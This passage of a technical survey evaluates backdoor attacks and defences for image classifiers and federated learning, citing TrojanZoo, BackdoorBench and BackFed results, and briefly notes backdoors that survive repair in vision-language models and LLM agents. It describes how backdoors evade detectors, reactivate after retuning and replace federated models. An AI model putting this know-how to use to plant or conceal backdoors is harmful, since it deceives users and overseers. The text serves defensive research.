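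Some defences try to reconstruct the trigger, and TrojanZoo scores the result by its size and its overlap with the real one. The overlap is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either. Against IMC, Neural Cleanse recovered a trigger of size 8.63, when the true size was 9. Size alone would have suggested a near-perfect reconstruction, but the overlap was only 0.13, about the same as for two nine-pixel masks with two pixels in common. But a low overlap doesn't prove that the recovered pattern is useless, because a network may respond to several patterns. The overlap is undefined for attacks whose trigger appears at random positions.

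TrojanZoo also records running time, per model for offline defences and per input for online ones, which work while the model is in use. Neural Cleanse took about 30 minutes per model and adversarial retraining nearly five hours. Among the online defences, STRIP took 0.18 seconds per image. NEO, which covers parts of an image to see whether the answer changes, took 7.7 seconds, and a method that projects images onto learned typical patterns took 24. Pang and colleagues describe the running time of the online defences as negligible, which is fair for STRIP, but the other two would be too slow for a moving car.

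### Detection rates and the choice of threshold

Attack success doesn't apply to defences that only flag suspicious inputs. Their two basic scores are the true positive rate, the share of triggered inputs they flag, and the false positive rate, the share of clean inputs they flag. A detector usually gives each input a number and flags the input if that number is beyond a threshold, so a looser threshold raises both rates. A true positive rate therefore means little without the false positive rate.

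Pang and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of clean images, then counted how many triggered images it caught. STRIP caught 99% of IMC's triggered images and 91% of Latent Backdoor's, but only 7% of BadNets', hardly more than the 5% that random flagging would catch. NEO's rates varied less, from 23% to 64%. Averaging over attacks would hide that STRIP works very well against two of them and barely works against several others.

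A defender can set a threshold this way in practice because doing so needs only clean images. Choosing the threshold that best separates clean from triggered images also needs examples of the trigger, which the defender usually lacks.

Even a 5% false positive rate may be too high. Suppose one image in 1,000 carries a trigger and the detector catches 99% of such images. Out of a million images, it would correctly flag 990 and wrongly flag 49,950, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

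Detectors that inspect whole models need a threshold too. Neural Cleanse and similar methods give every class a score $s_c$, such as the size of the smallest pattern that sends other images to that class. The anomaly index measures how far a class is from the rest:

$$\text{anomaly index of class } c = \frac{|s_c - \text{median}(s)|}{\text{MAD}},$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of the scores from their median. If the median pattern size is 60 pixels and the MAD is 10, a class that needs only 20 pixels has an index of 4.

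Pang and colleagues say that a class with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being anomalous. That figure applies to one class at a time and assumes normally distributed scores and a MAD multiplied by about 1.48. But a detector looks at the most extreme class. If ten classes had independent, normally distributed scores, at least one would have an index above 2 in about 37% of models with no backdoor. Researchers therefore need to measure the false alarm rate on clean models directly.

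Small changes to the threshold can also change the result. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, Neural Cleanse's average index was above 2 for six of the eight attacks but above 2.5 for only three. It was 3.08 for BadNets, 2.12 for Latent Backdoor and 1.66 for IMC.

### What average clean accuracy hides

The Input-Aware repair described earlier raised average accuracy while one class lost about a quarter of its images. Song and colleagues use such cases to separate a repaired model's overall accuracy from how well it preserves its earlier performance on each class. If $A_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$, the preservation loss is

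$$D_c = \max\big(0,\; A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\big).$$

Here the max(0, ...) term is useful because it stops a gain in one class from cancelling a loss in another. Song and colleagues summarise the results with the worst-class loss (the largest $D_c$) and the tail loss (the average over the worst-affected fifth of the classes).

"Before" means the backdoored model just before the repair, not a benign model trained without poison. This comparison is right for someone who already uses the model and wants no class to get worse, but it leaves out any damage from the attack itself. If a clean-label attack had already ruined the model's performance on the target class, a repair that left that performance unchanged would be scored as causing no loss.

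The main experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, three attacks (BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware) and six repair methods, including D3, which pushes the network's weights away from their backdoored values. Each method ran three times on the same victim model, with clean images equal to 5% of the training set.

Song and colleagues saved each method's output at several settings, such as different numbers of epochs or amounts of pruning. They discarded versions with attack success above 10% and kept the one with the highest clean accuracy. A real defender could not measure attack success to make this choice, but the procedure presents each method at its best by the usual scores. For BadNets on CIFAR-100, it gave these results:

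| Repair | Attack success | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Tail loss (points) | Worst-class loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.81% | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 |
| Fine-pruning | 3.74% | −0.55 | 6.53 | 16.00 |
| ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| I-BAU | 0.77% | −4.60 | 17.25 | 29.00 |
| D3 | 2.06% | −7.72 | 18.22 | 29.67 |
| NAD | 0.94% | −8.98 | 21.98 | 30.33 |

ANP reduced accuracy on the attacker's target class by 52 points, even though it looks much safer than D3 when judged by average accuracy. The target was the worst-affected class in all three repetitions. ANP may have pruned neurons that the network used both for the backdoor and for recognising that class.

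The smaller worst-class losses are less reliable evidence of damage. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so each image changes a class's accuracy by one percentage point. If a harmless change to the network flipped ten answers per class, with gains and losses equally likely, the largest loss among the 100 classes would typically be about eight points by chance. The smallest worst-class losses on CIFAR-100 were 9 to 10 points, so they may be mostly noise, but ANP's 52-point loss cannot be.

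CIFAR-10 gives firmer evidence because it has 1,000 test images per class. When ANP repaired a model backdoored with BadNets, average accuracy fell by 1.20 points, but accuracy on the target class fell by 15.53. No other class lost more than 2.03 points.

Checking only the target class would often miss the worst damage, because that class was never the worst-affected in 36 of the 48 combinations of data set, attack and repair. With WaNet on GTSRB, the target class lost nothing, while other classes lost between 5.33 and 16.39 points. Different repairs also damaged different classes. When Song and colleagues compared the worst-affected fifth of classes for pairs of repair methods, the median overlap was 0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

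The pattern also appeared with other target classes, networks and clean-label attacks, but its size varied. On CIFAR-100 with WaNet, ANP's tail loss was 2.63 points on VGG19-BN and 15.42 on PreAct-ResNet18. With SIG, a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes, one repair left average accuracy almost unchanged and the worst class lost 1.47 points. A repair can therefore preserve accuracy well in every class, but readers can't tell from average accuracy which repairs do.

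### Does low attack success mean that the backdoor is gone?

Attack success measures whether a particular trigger works at a particular moment. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) examines models in which the trigger rarely works. It reports that these models evaded four detectors, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, but were still much easier to steer towards the attacker's class than clean models were.

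A repaired model may be in a similar state. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They used BackdoorBench to plant four kinds of backdoor and repaired the models with five methods, including ANP, I-BAU and FST. They then trained each repaired model further, for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label.

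All five methods had reduced attack success to a low level, but the backdoors came back quickly. Attack success rose back to about 82% on average in models repaired with ANP, and to about 85% in those repaired with FST.

The retuning images contained poison, so the models could have learned a new backdoor. To check this, Min and colleagues gave the same training to models that had never had a backdoor and to models repaired with "exact purification", in which the defender knows the trigger and trains on triggered images with their correct labels. The attack success rate stayed low in both groups. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, retuning raised it only from 1.34% to 2.22% after exact purification. The other repairs had evidently left something in the models that made the backdoor easy to relearn.

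Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored model it came from. With ordinary repairs, attack success recovered by more than 20 points over the range where the backdoored model supplied more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored model supplied more than 80%. Ordinary repairs had therefore left the weights too close to those of the backdoored model. Min and colleagues' own method, path-aware minimization (PAM), pushes the weights further away, and it kept attack success after retuning at 4.55% in the same CIFAR-10 setting.

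Retuning requires an attacker who can change the repaired model or poison its later training data. Min and colleagues also developed an attack that leaves the model unchanged and adds a small, image-specific change to triggered inputs. It raised attack success by 66 percentage points on average. They say it needs only queries, but their published formula also uses the outputs of a retuned copy of the repaired model. The attack is harder for someone who doesn't know which defence was used. When Min and colleagues optimised the changes for one defence and tested them on models repaired with other defences, attack success averaged 32.1%.

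Evidence from inside the networks points the same way. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, introduced the backdoor existence coefficient. They find the neurons most involved in the backdoor and compare their responses to triggered images in the repaired model, the victim and a clean model. If $S_l(\cdot,\cdot)$ is the similarity of two models' responses in layer $l$, the coefficient over $L$ layers is

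$$\rho = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{S_l(\text{repaired}, \text{victim}) - S_l(\text{clean}, \text{victim})}{1 - S_l(\text{clean}, \text{victim})}.$$

The coefficient is 1 for the victim model and 0 for the clean model. Many repaired models had high coefficients even though attack success was close to zero, and slightly altered triggers could reactivate their backdoors. Calculating the coefficient requires the trigger, the victim model and a clean model, so it is suited to experimenters rather than ordinary defenders.

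Two years later, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the retuning test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. They also tested a new repair, BI-BAU, which generates images that activate the backdoor and trains the model to label them correctly. These are the averages:

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success after repair | Attack success after retuning |
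|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91% | 25.49% | 68.33% |
| RNP | 84.59% | 27.22% | 52.98% |
| ANP | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% |
| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% |
| Ideal repair with the real trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% |

BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. RNP makes the network unlearn and relearn clean images to identify which neurons to prune. Someone choosing among the five earlier methods by the usual score, attack success after repair, would have picked SAU, which had the lowest. But after retuning, SAU had the highest attack success of the five.

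PAM did much worse here than in Min and colleagues' experiments. Some of the added attacks are harder to remove, but they cannot fully explain the gap, because PAM held BadNets to 3.90% after retuning at 5% poisoning in 2024, compared with 58.10% in 2026. Min and colleagues had chosen PAM's main setting separately for different attacks, which may explain part of the gap. A retuning score therefore depends on the settings of both the repair and the retuning, just as attack success does.

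The ideal repair, which trains the model with the real trigger, also serves as a check on the test itself. Attack success after retuning still averaged 10.04%, mostly because of Refool, an attack that uses reflections as triggers and regained 70.80%. For seven of the ten attacks, success was below 1%. High attack success after retuning can therefore mean that a trigger is easy to learn, so each attack needs its own control.

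BI-BAU came close to the ideal repair on average, but it reduced clean accuracy by about six points, from 90.32%. It worked less well on a vision transformer, where the version in the table left attack success at 19.30% after retuning and at 54.98% for BadNets.

Backdoors have also survived repair in other kinds of model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore high attack success after two pruning-based repairs. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the defender fine-tuned language-model agents to respond harmlessly to a second trigger, to try to displace the original backdoor. This erased the original backdoor in 56 of 100 cases. It was still detectable in the other 44, and fully intact in 15 of those.

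## What did the toolkits' own large experiments find?

TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench each came with a large study of image classifiers. Pang and colleagues published the TrojanZoo study in 2022, covering eight attacks and 12 defences. Wu and colleagues published one set of BackdoorBench results that year and a larger one in 2024. Later work supports some of the findings and casts doubt on others.

Each TrojanZoo figure is an average over ten backdoored models, with 100 triggered images tested on each. When Pang and colleagues compared triggers, they limited the training steps so that every attack reduced clean accuracy by less than 3%, because an attack can look stronger if it damages the network more.

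### How much the trigger changes the result

With a 3 × 3 trigger on CIFAR-10, BadNets succeeded 72.4% of the time when the trigger was faint (transparency 0.8) and 94.5% when it was opaque (transparency 0). This difference alone could change how good a defence looks. If a defence left attack success at 20% in both cases and did not affect clean accuracy, its DER would be 0.76 against the faint trigger and 0.87 against the opaque one.

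Pang and colleagues changed other details of the same attack too:

| BadNets on CIFAR-10 | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Faint 3 × 3 square, added by retraining a clean network | 72.4% |
| Faint 3 × 3 square, network trained from scratch | 76.9% |
| Opaque 3 × 3 square | 94.5% |
| Nine faint pixels scattered at random | 97.6% |

They suggest that scattering the pixels helps because it gives the attacker more possible triggers to choose from. This cannot explain the result for BadNets, because BadNets does not optimise its trigger.

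A trigger's transparency affected attack success more than its size did. Enlarging a faint trigger from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels raised the success of most attacks by less than ten points, but raising its transparency above 0.6 made most of them fail much more often. The exceptions were Latent Backdoor and IMC, which both optimise more than the final label. When Pang and colleagues gave BadNets a jointly optimised trigger, its success at a transparency of 0.9 rose by more than 60 points.

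On CIFAR-10, the IMC attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with a trigger of one opaque pixel. But on ImageNet, with a one-pixel trigger at a transparency of 0.3, every attack succeeded only about 10% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance with the ten classes in the experiment.

On the harder images, success rates differed greatly between attacks. With a faint 7 × 7 trigger on ImageNet, IMC succeeded 96.6% of the time, while six other attacks scored between 11% and 12%. Pang and colleagues attribute such differences to the complexity of the data, but the trigger also covered much less of the image, about 0.1% compared with 0.9% for a 3 × 3 trigger on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 allows a cleaner comparison because its images are the same size as CIFAR-10's in TrojanZoo. With the faint trigger, BadNets succeeded 64.5% of the time on CIFAR-100, about eight percentage points lower than on CIFAR-10.

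Later BackdoorBench tests by Wu and colleagues confirm that trigger strength matters. Across eight attacks, success depended heavily on the settings that made the trigger more visible. The label-consistent attack, for example, weakened significantly once the trigger's amplitude fell below 0.2 on a scale up to 1.

Some of TrojanZoo's exact figures are less certain. One table in the paper gives the 72.4% for BadNets at a transparency of 0.8, while another gives it at a transparency of 0. The paper also reports success rates of both 52.1% and 79.2% for the reflection attack Refool under what appear to be the same conditions.

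### Fine-tuning and transfer between datasets

A victim who downloads a network may retrain only its final classifier or fine-tune all of it. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, retraining only the classifier lowered attack success by at most 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning the whole network weakened most attacks much more. TrojanNN's success rate fell from 91.5% to 27.1% and Refool's from 79.2% to 12.4%, but IMC still succeeded 88.7% of the time, and Latent Backdoor succeeded even more often.

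The type of classifier had less influence. Pang and colleagues describe the attacks as insensitive to it, which is true of Latent Backdoor and IMC, but Refool lost almost 18 points when the victim used a support vector machine instead of a neural layer.

The order changed when the victim used the network for a different dataset. The attacker planted a backdoor with an opaque trigger in a network trained on ImageNet, and the victim adapted that network to CIFAR-10:

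| Attack | Success after transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| BadNets | 77.0% |
| TrojanNN | 26.9% |
| IMC | 14.3% |
| Refool | 11.0% |
| Latent Backdoor | 10.0% |

When transferred from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, the two attacks that best survived fine-tuning did little better than chance, while BadNets, the simplest, did best. Pang and colleagues think that stronger attacks fit their trigger and network too closely to the original training data. They conclude that weaker attacks transfer better, but their evidence comes mostly from BadNets. Most attacks failed when transferred from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

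In later experiments, fine-tuning also removed some backdoors, such as BadNets, much better than others, such as Blended. BackdoorBench's two studies did not repeat the transfer between datasets.

### Trade-offs between types of defence

Pang and colleagues compared defences that alter each incoming image with defences that repair the network. The table gives the fall in attack success in percentage points, and the clean accuracy that each defence cost a network with no backdoor:

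| Defence | BadNets | Latent Backdoor | IMC | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Down-upsampling | 2.2 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Manifold projection | 6.0 | 42.6 | 16.0 | 11.2 |
| Fine-pruning | 82.9 | 27.6 | 26.9 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial retraining | 83.2 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 11.1 |

The first three defences alter the image. Randomised smoothing averages the network's predictions over slightly noisy copies of the image, down-upsampling shrinks the image and then enlarges it, and manifold projection rebuilds it from learned typical patterns. The other two defences repair the network.

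Pang and colleagues conclude that defences must trade off robustness against clean accuracy, and that manifold projection and adversarial retraining both work against attacks in general. The figures support the second conclusion for adversarial retraining, but manifold projection reduced accuracy just as much and barely affected BadNets. Fine-pruning is an exception to the trade-off, since it stopped most BadNets attacks with almost no loss of accuracy, but it didn't work against some other attacks.

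Among methods that inspect a finished model, ABS, which searches for suspicious neurons, gave the strongest warnings for most attacks, including IMC, which Neural Cleanse tended to miss. But Neural Cleanse usually reconstructed the trigger more accurately. For BadNets, its reconstruction had an overlap of 0.55 with the real trigger, compared with 0.42 for ABS. ABS was more accurate for Latent Backdoor and IMC.

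The 2025 re-evaluation by Abad and colleagues also found that many defences reduce clean accuracy. However, its results for individual methods varied so much between datasets that TrojanZoo's ranking should not be assumed to hold for other data.

### BackdoorBench's missing experiments

BackdoorBench tested more combinations than TrojanZoo, but fewer than its headline figures. The 2022 total of 8,000 pairs includes 800 runs with no defence and some pairs that Wu and colleagues did not report. Their supplement gives no VGG-19 results for two defences, ANP and DBD, which removes 320 pairs. ANP needs batch normalisation layers, which this version of the network lacked, and DBD, which first learns image features without labels, was unstable on it. More pairs are missing for clean-label attacks because their poisoning rates are limited.

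The 2024 study reports 11,492 of the 15,360 pairs in its full grid. Wu and colleagues do not list the 3,868 missing pairs, but they mention that the pruning methods ANP, EP and BNP need batch normalisation. ConvNeXt-tiny and the vision transformer normally use another kind of normalisation, so 1,440 pairs would be missing because these defences cannot run on either network. The two clean-label attacks, LC and SIG, cannot reach the higher poisoning rates on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which would remove about 580 more. These restrictions could therefore explain roughly half of the gap.

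Runs are missing more often in some settings than in others, which can skew comparisons between averages. An average for ANP covers different networks from an average for fine-tuning, and an average at 10% poisoning includes fewer clean-label attacks than one at 0.1%. A fair ranking of defences from the leaderboard would use only the combinations for which every defence has a result.

### Which attacks and datasets were hardest

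For their overview, Wu and colleagues used PreAct-ResNet18 with 5% poisoning. Most defences reduced attack success without a large loss of clean accuracy, and most scored well against BadNets. However, Abad and colleagues later found that several defences reduced clean accuracy even in networks with no backdoor.

Blended, a 2017 attack, was much harder to remove than BadNets. Its DER was low on all four datasets under most defences. A weak attack would also produce a low DER, but Blended was probably not weak. Its success rate without a defence was high on CIFAR-10, and the 2022 supplement by Wu and colleagues describes that rate as the most stable of all the attacks across datasets.

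In the January 2024 version of their study, Wu and colleagues suggested that Blended's fixed pattern may partly explain its strength, but also makes the attack less stealthy. But BadNets also uses a fixed pattern, and most defences removed it easily. Blended's strength may also be partly due to BackdoorBench's defences using clean images from the victim's own training data. Wei and colleagues found such images less effective against Blended than unseen ones.

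How well the Blended attack resists defences also depends on the setting. NAD and PDB almost eliminated it in Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments. Blended is a useful test, but a defence that removes it may still fail against other attacks.

Most defences scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a problem with larger datasets. Image size alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because they list both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. Tiny ImageNet has twice as many classes and twice as many training images as CIFAR-100, and it is harder to classify even without an attack. Many of the defences also kept settings that their developers had chosen for smaller datasets.

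The decline varied by method. In January 2024, Wu and colleagues noted that ANP was effective on the three smaller datasets but much weaker on Tiny ImageNet. In the 2022 supplement, however, ABL was very effective on Tiny ImageNet against every attack. The re-evaluation on ImageNet-1K supports the general warning, since several methods that worked on smaller data failed there.

The January version also called activation clustering and Spectral Signatures ineffective on every dataset and unsuitable for further use. The July version left out this judgement, but Abad and colleagues' results support it for Spectral Signatures.

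### How the network affects the attack

In the first study, Wu and colleagues found that several attacks, including BadNets and WaNet, failed to plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3 at 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10. They suggest studying how to design more robust networks. However, EfficientNet-B3 classified only 64.69% of test images correctly without any attack, compared with 93.90% for PreAct-ResNet18. It may have failed to learn the trigger for the same reason it learned the ordinary classes poorly. The 2024 study did not use this network.

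The two toolkits only partly agree about other networks. Pang and colleagues found ResNet the most vulnerable, followed by DenseNet and VGG. In BackdoorBench's 2024 study, attacks that vary the trigger between images also did worse on VGG19-BN, but BadNets did especially well on it. Wu and colleagues suspect that residual connections, shortcuts that carry signals past some layers, help triggers spread through a network. These connections cannot fully explain the differences in vulnerability, because BadNets did well on VGG, which has none.

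A small test in the 2022 supplement gave early evidence that backdoor defences can work poorly on vision transformers. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse lowered attack success but also reduced clean accuracy, and ABL failed against most attacks. Abad and colleagues later found the same weakness in many more defences.

### Why more poison can make an attack easier to remove

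Without a defence, attack success usually rises with the poisoning rate. In BackdoorBench's experiments on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, attack success after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse tended to rise with the poisoning rate at first and then fall sharply at the highest rates. All four defences train the victim model on a small set of clean images.

Wu and colleagues' explanation, which Zhu and colleagues later also gave for Blended, is that fine-tuning barely changes a model that already fits the clean images well. A heavily poisoned model makes more mistakes, and correcting them changes the weights enough to disturb the backdoor.

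Wu and colleagues' main evidence comes from the label-consistent attack. The victim model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly at 5% poisoning and 92% at 10%. Fine-tuning also changed its neurons' responses to triggered images much more at 10%.

However, this attack is an unusual example because, as described earlier, at 10% poisoning it may leave the network unable to recognise airplanes without the trigger. About a tenth of the fine-tuning images should be airplanes, so this failure alone could lower accuracy on the fine-tuning set by up to ten points. The fall from 99% to 92% may therefore reflect one missing class rather than a poorer fit to clean images in general. Fine-tuning would still have to change the weights to restore that class, but a dirty-label attack such as BadNets would not create the same problem because it leaves most airplanes unaltered.

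Two other types of defence also benefited from more poison:

- ABL sets aside the 500 training images that the network seems to learn fastest. For the label-consistent attack, none of them were poisoned at a rate of 5%, and all 500 were at 10%.
- ANP pruned 328 neurons at 5% and 466 at 10% when it faced SIG, the attack with faint stripes.

Both cases occur because heavier poisoning makes the backdoor stand out more. But SIG is also a clean-label attack, so all three detailed examples involve the special case in which the attacker alters every image of the target class. The same pattern also appears with BadNets, a dirty-label attack. According to the supplement by Wu and colleagues, NAD's results against BadNets rose and then fell on VGG-19 and MobileNetV3-Large, though they kept rising on DenseNet-161.

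The pattern on PreAct-ResNet18 is unlikely to be due to one random seed. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five seeds and found similar curves, and most methods' results differed little between runs. ABL's results varied more at low poisoning rates because it often set aside the wrong images.

Methods that try to filter out poisoned training examples usually showed the opposite trend. Wu and colleagues suggest that these methods miss more poisoned examples when the training set contains more of them, and that the missed examples are enough to plant the backdoor.

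Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, given earlier, fit both trends. Attack success rose steadily with the poisoning rate when the defence was Spectral Signatures, a filtering method, but peaked at 1% poisoning when it was NAD. The peak in BackdoorBench's example was at 5%, so no single poisoning rate is hardest for every defence.

The percentage of training images poisoned can also be a misleading basis for comparing results across datasets. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, reports that an attack's success at a fixed percentage can depend strongly on the size of the dataset. Poisoning 1% means altering 500 images in CIFAR-10 but 1,000 in Tiny ImageNet.

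The attacker's choice of images to alter also matters, especially when few are altered. At 1% poisoning, Wu and colleagues found that choosing images at random generally worked better than choosing those the network was least confident about. At 10%, most selection methods gave similar results.

ABL assumes that networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. In the 2024 study, this was true of Blended and SIG in most settings, but the network learned BadNets examples more slowly than clean ones. Wu and colleagues think that data augmentation interferes with BadNets' small square. If so, training did include augmentation, as the clean accuracy discussed earlier also suggests.

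### What if the attacker knows the defence?

All these experiments used a fixed list of attacks, which limits what they can show about security. A defence may stop all 12 attacks in BackdoorBench's large study because none of them was designed to evade it. A real attacker can read about the defence, find the assumption it depends on and design a backdoor that violates it.

Pang and colleagues tested this by adapting IMC to four defences, one from each category in TrojanZoo. The changes for STRIP and ABS were described earlier. For manifold projection, which uses a network to rebuild images, they trained a substitute for that network and optimised the trigger to survive the rebuilding. For adversarial retraining, they trained the backdoored model from the start to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs, so that the defence would change the model little.

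The adapted attack did much better than the original in all four cases. With a 6 × 6 trigger, adapting to manifold projection raised attack success by 80%. The gains were generally greater with larger triggers, which Pang and colleagues attribute to their giving the attacker more freedom. Part of the difference may reflect how much room there was for improvement, since unadapted IMC already succeeded 84% of the time against manifold projection in the main comparison of defences.

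They conclude that attackers could evade most existing defences, but the experiment tests only four defences against one attack. In that attack, the attacker controls training and adds a term to the training objective. An attacker who can only add poisoned images to the dataset cannot do this, so the result does not show that such an attacker could evade the defences.

An attack is adaptive only in relation to the defence it was designed to evade, so including an attack described as adaptive in the fixed list does not solve the problem. TrojanZoo's list contains ABE, which trains the network to give clean and triggered images similar internal features. This should help it evade detectors that compare those features, but fine-pruning still cut its success rate by 84.5 points.

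Open toolkits make adaptive tests easier, because the code for both attacks and defences is available and can be changed. The toolkits helped Pang and colleagues to attack ABS, and Min and colleagues to attack repaired models.

Someone still has to design each attack, and many of the defence papers in Abad and colleagues' survey did not consider an attacker who adapts to the defence. BackdoorBench's 11,492 attack-defence pairs don't include such an attacker either, because they use the same 12 attacks against every defence.

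## What has to change for audio, mixed data and federated learning?

Much of an image toolkit works for any classifier. The poisoned training set, clean accuracy and attack success rate are all defined in terms of inputs and labels, so they apply to sound recordings as well as photographs. The trigger function and every defence that depends on how an image is stored need rewriting.

In audio, a trigger might be a short tone mixed into a spoken command. The size, position and transparency of an image trigger correspond to the tone's duration, its timing in the recording and its volume relative to the speech. The order of processing matters, as it did with random crops, because many audio networks first convert a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. An experimenter could use unmodified image code to paste a white square into that picture, but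 the result might not match any sound that an attacker could play.

Some defences transfer more easily than others:

- Fine-tuning, ABL and activation clustering use the network's weights, training errors or internal features, so they need little change.
- Neural Cleanse searches by tiny adjustments. This suits sound waves, but a word in a sentence or a link in a graph is either there or not, so the search needs a different method.
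- STRIP relies on blending. Two recordings can play at once, but two sentences have no average, so a version for text has to swap words instead.
- ShrinkPad resizes a picture, which has no obvious counterpart in text or graphs.

### Toolkits for several kinds of data

BackdoorMBTI, which appeared in November 2024, covers images, text and audio with 11 datasets, 17 attacks and seven defences. Its developers adapted the defences to work beyond images and accounted for low-quality data, which image benchmarks usually leave out. Noisy recordings are common in practice, and a defence that flags unusual training examples may discard them and keep poisoned ones.

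A shared toolkit does not make results comparable across kinds of data. If fine-tuning removes a backdoor from a speech model but not from an image model, the reason could be the data, the network or a weaker trigger in the speech model. There is no common scale for comparing the strength of an audio trigger, such as a faint tone, with that of an image trigger, such as a faint square.

Mercier and colleagues designed Backdoor Pony for a wider audience. They added graph data to the other three kinds and replaced the command line with a web page. The user picks a dataset, an attack and a defence, and can enter several comma-separated values for a setting. The tool then runs every combination and plots the results. It also prevents users from taking steps in the wrong order, such as starting an attack before choosing a model.

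The price is a small collection of methods:

| Data | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 2 | 3 |
| Audio | 1 | 1 |
| Text | 1 | 1 |
| Graphs | 2 | 0 |

Audio has only one attack and one defence, so neither can be ranked against alternatives. The 2023 version also did not accept a user's own model or dataset, so a company could not use it to check a product. Mercier and colleagues left out Blended because they considered its performance very similar to BadNets'. The two may succeed equally often on an undefended network, but BackdoorBench's experiments showed that Blended was much harder to remove, so leaving it out makes the image defences look more effective.

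Backdoor Pony saves a record of the user's choices, which helps them repeat a run. The published example, a test on film reviews, lists the target class, the trigger, the poisoning rate and the defence's threshold, but no random seed. The reported accuracies are 50.8% and 52.8%, hardly better than guessing whether a review is positive or negative. The tool is a good way to learn how an experiment works, but a beginner could easily finish one without noticing that the model had learned almost nothing.

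### Models that combine or generate data

A toolkit that supports several kinds of data may not support a model that takes them together. In a vision-language model that answers written questions about pictures, for example, an attacker can put the trigger in the picture, the question or both. If the backdoor is meant to activate only when both parts of the trigger are present, an experimenter has to measure attack success with each part alone as well as with the two together. Otherwise, a backdoor that needs only the picture trigger could be mistaken for one that needs both.

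Models that generate text or images have no target class either. The attacker may want a particular sentence, object or style, so someone has to decide which outputs count as a success. A rule that looks for an exact phrase will miss paraphrases, and a second model used as a judge will make mistakes, so the choice of judge should be one of the fixed settings. Clean accuracy also needs a replacement, such as the quality of generated images and how well they match their descriptions. DER depends on clean accuracy, so it has to change too.

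### How federated learning changes the attacker

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of clients. Each client trains the model on its local data and returns the changed weights, which the server combines.

Let $\theta^t$ be the shared model in round $t$, $\theta_i^t$ the version that client $i$ returns, $K$ the number of selected clients and $\eta$ the server's learning rate. Plain averaging, or FedAvg, gives

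$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(\theta_i^t - \theta^t\big).$$

With $\eta = 1$, the new model is the average of the clients' models. With $\eta = 0.1$, the server moves the current model only a tenth of the way to that average.

In federated learning, the attacker controls some of the clients and can change anything about their training, but can't alter the other clients' data or the server. Neither of BackdoorBench's threat models describes this attacker, who has more power than someone who only poisons data and less than someone who trains the whole model.

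A malicious client can also mount a model-replacement attack, in which it multiplies its update by about $K/\eta$ to cancel the averaging. With ten clients and $\eta = 1$, a tenfold update replaces the shared model with the attacker's, provided the honest updates are small. Honest updates are smallest once the model has finished learning, so the attack's success depends partly on when it starts.

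### What BackFed fixes

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present a toolkit and benchmark for this setting. They found that earlier papers differed in nearly every choice that federated learning adds. The table shows some of these differences and the values they chose for CIFAR-10:

| Setting | Earlier papers | BackFed on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | Different numbers and shares | 10 of 100 |
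| When they take part | Once, at fixed intervals, or in every round of the attack | Whenever the server happens to select them |
| Unevenness of the data (α) | 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Averaging | Equal, or weighted by each client's amount of data | Equal |
| Attackers' training data | Shared or separate | Separate |

The number α controls how the experimenter divides each class among the clients. A low value leaves many clients with only a few classes, while a high value gives every client a similar mixture. Giving every client equal weight in the average stops an attacker from gaining influence by claiming to have more data.

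The model first trains for 2,000 rounds without an attack and reaches 74.01% clean accuracy, far below the 93.65% of BackdoorBench's centrally trained network. If the experiment includes a defence, the server runs it for 300 more rounds before the attack starts, to let the model adjust. The attack lasts 300 rounds, and training then continues for another 300 rounds without one. Malicious clients make up a tenth of all clients and poison 20 of the 64 images in each of their training batches, so on average about 3% of the images used in training carry the trigger.

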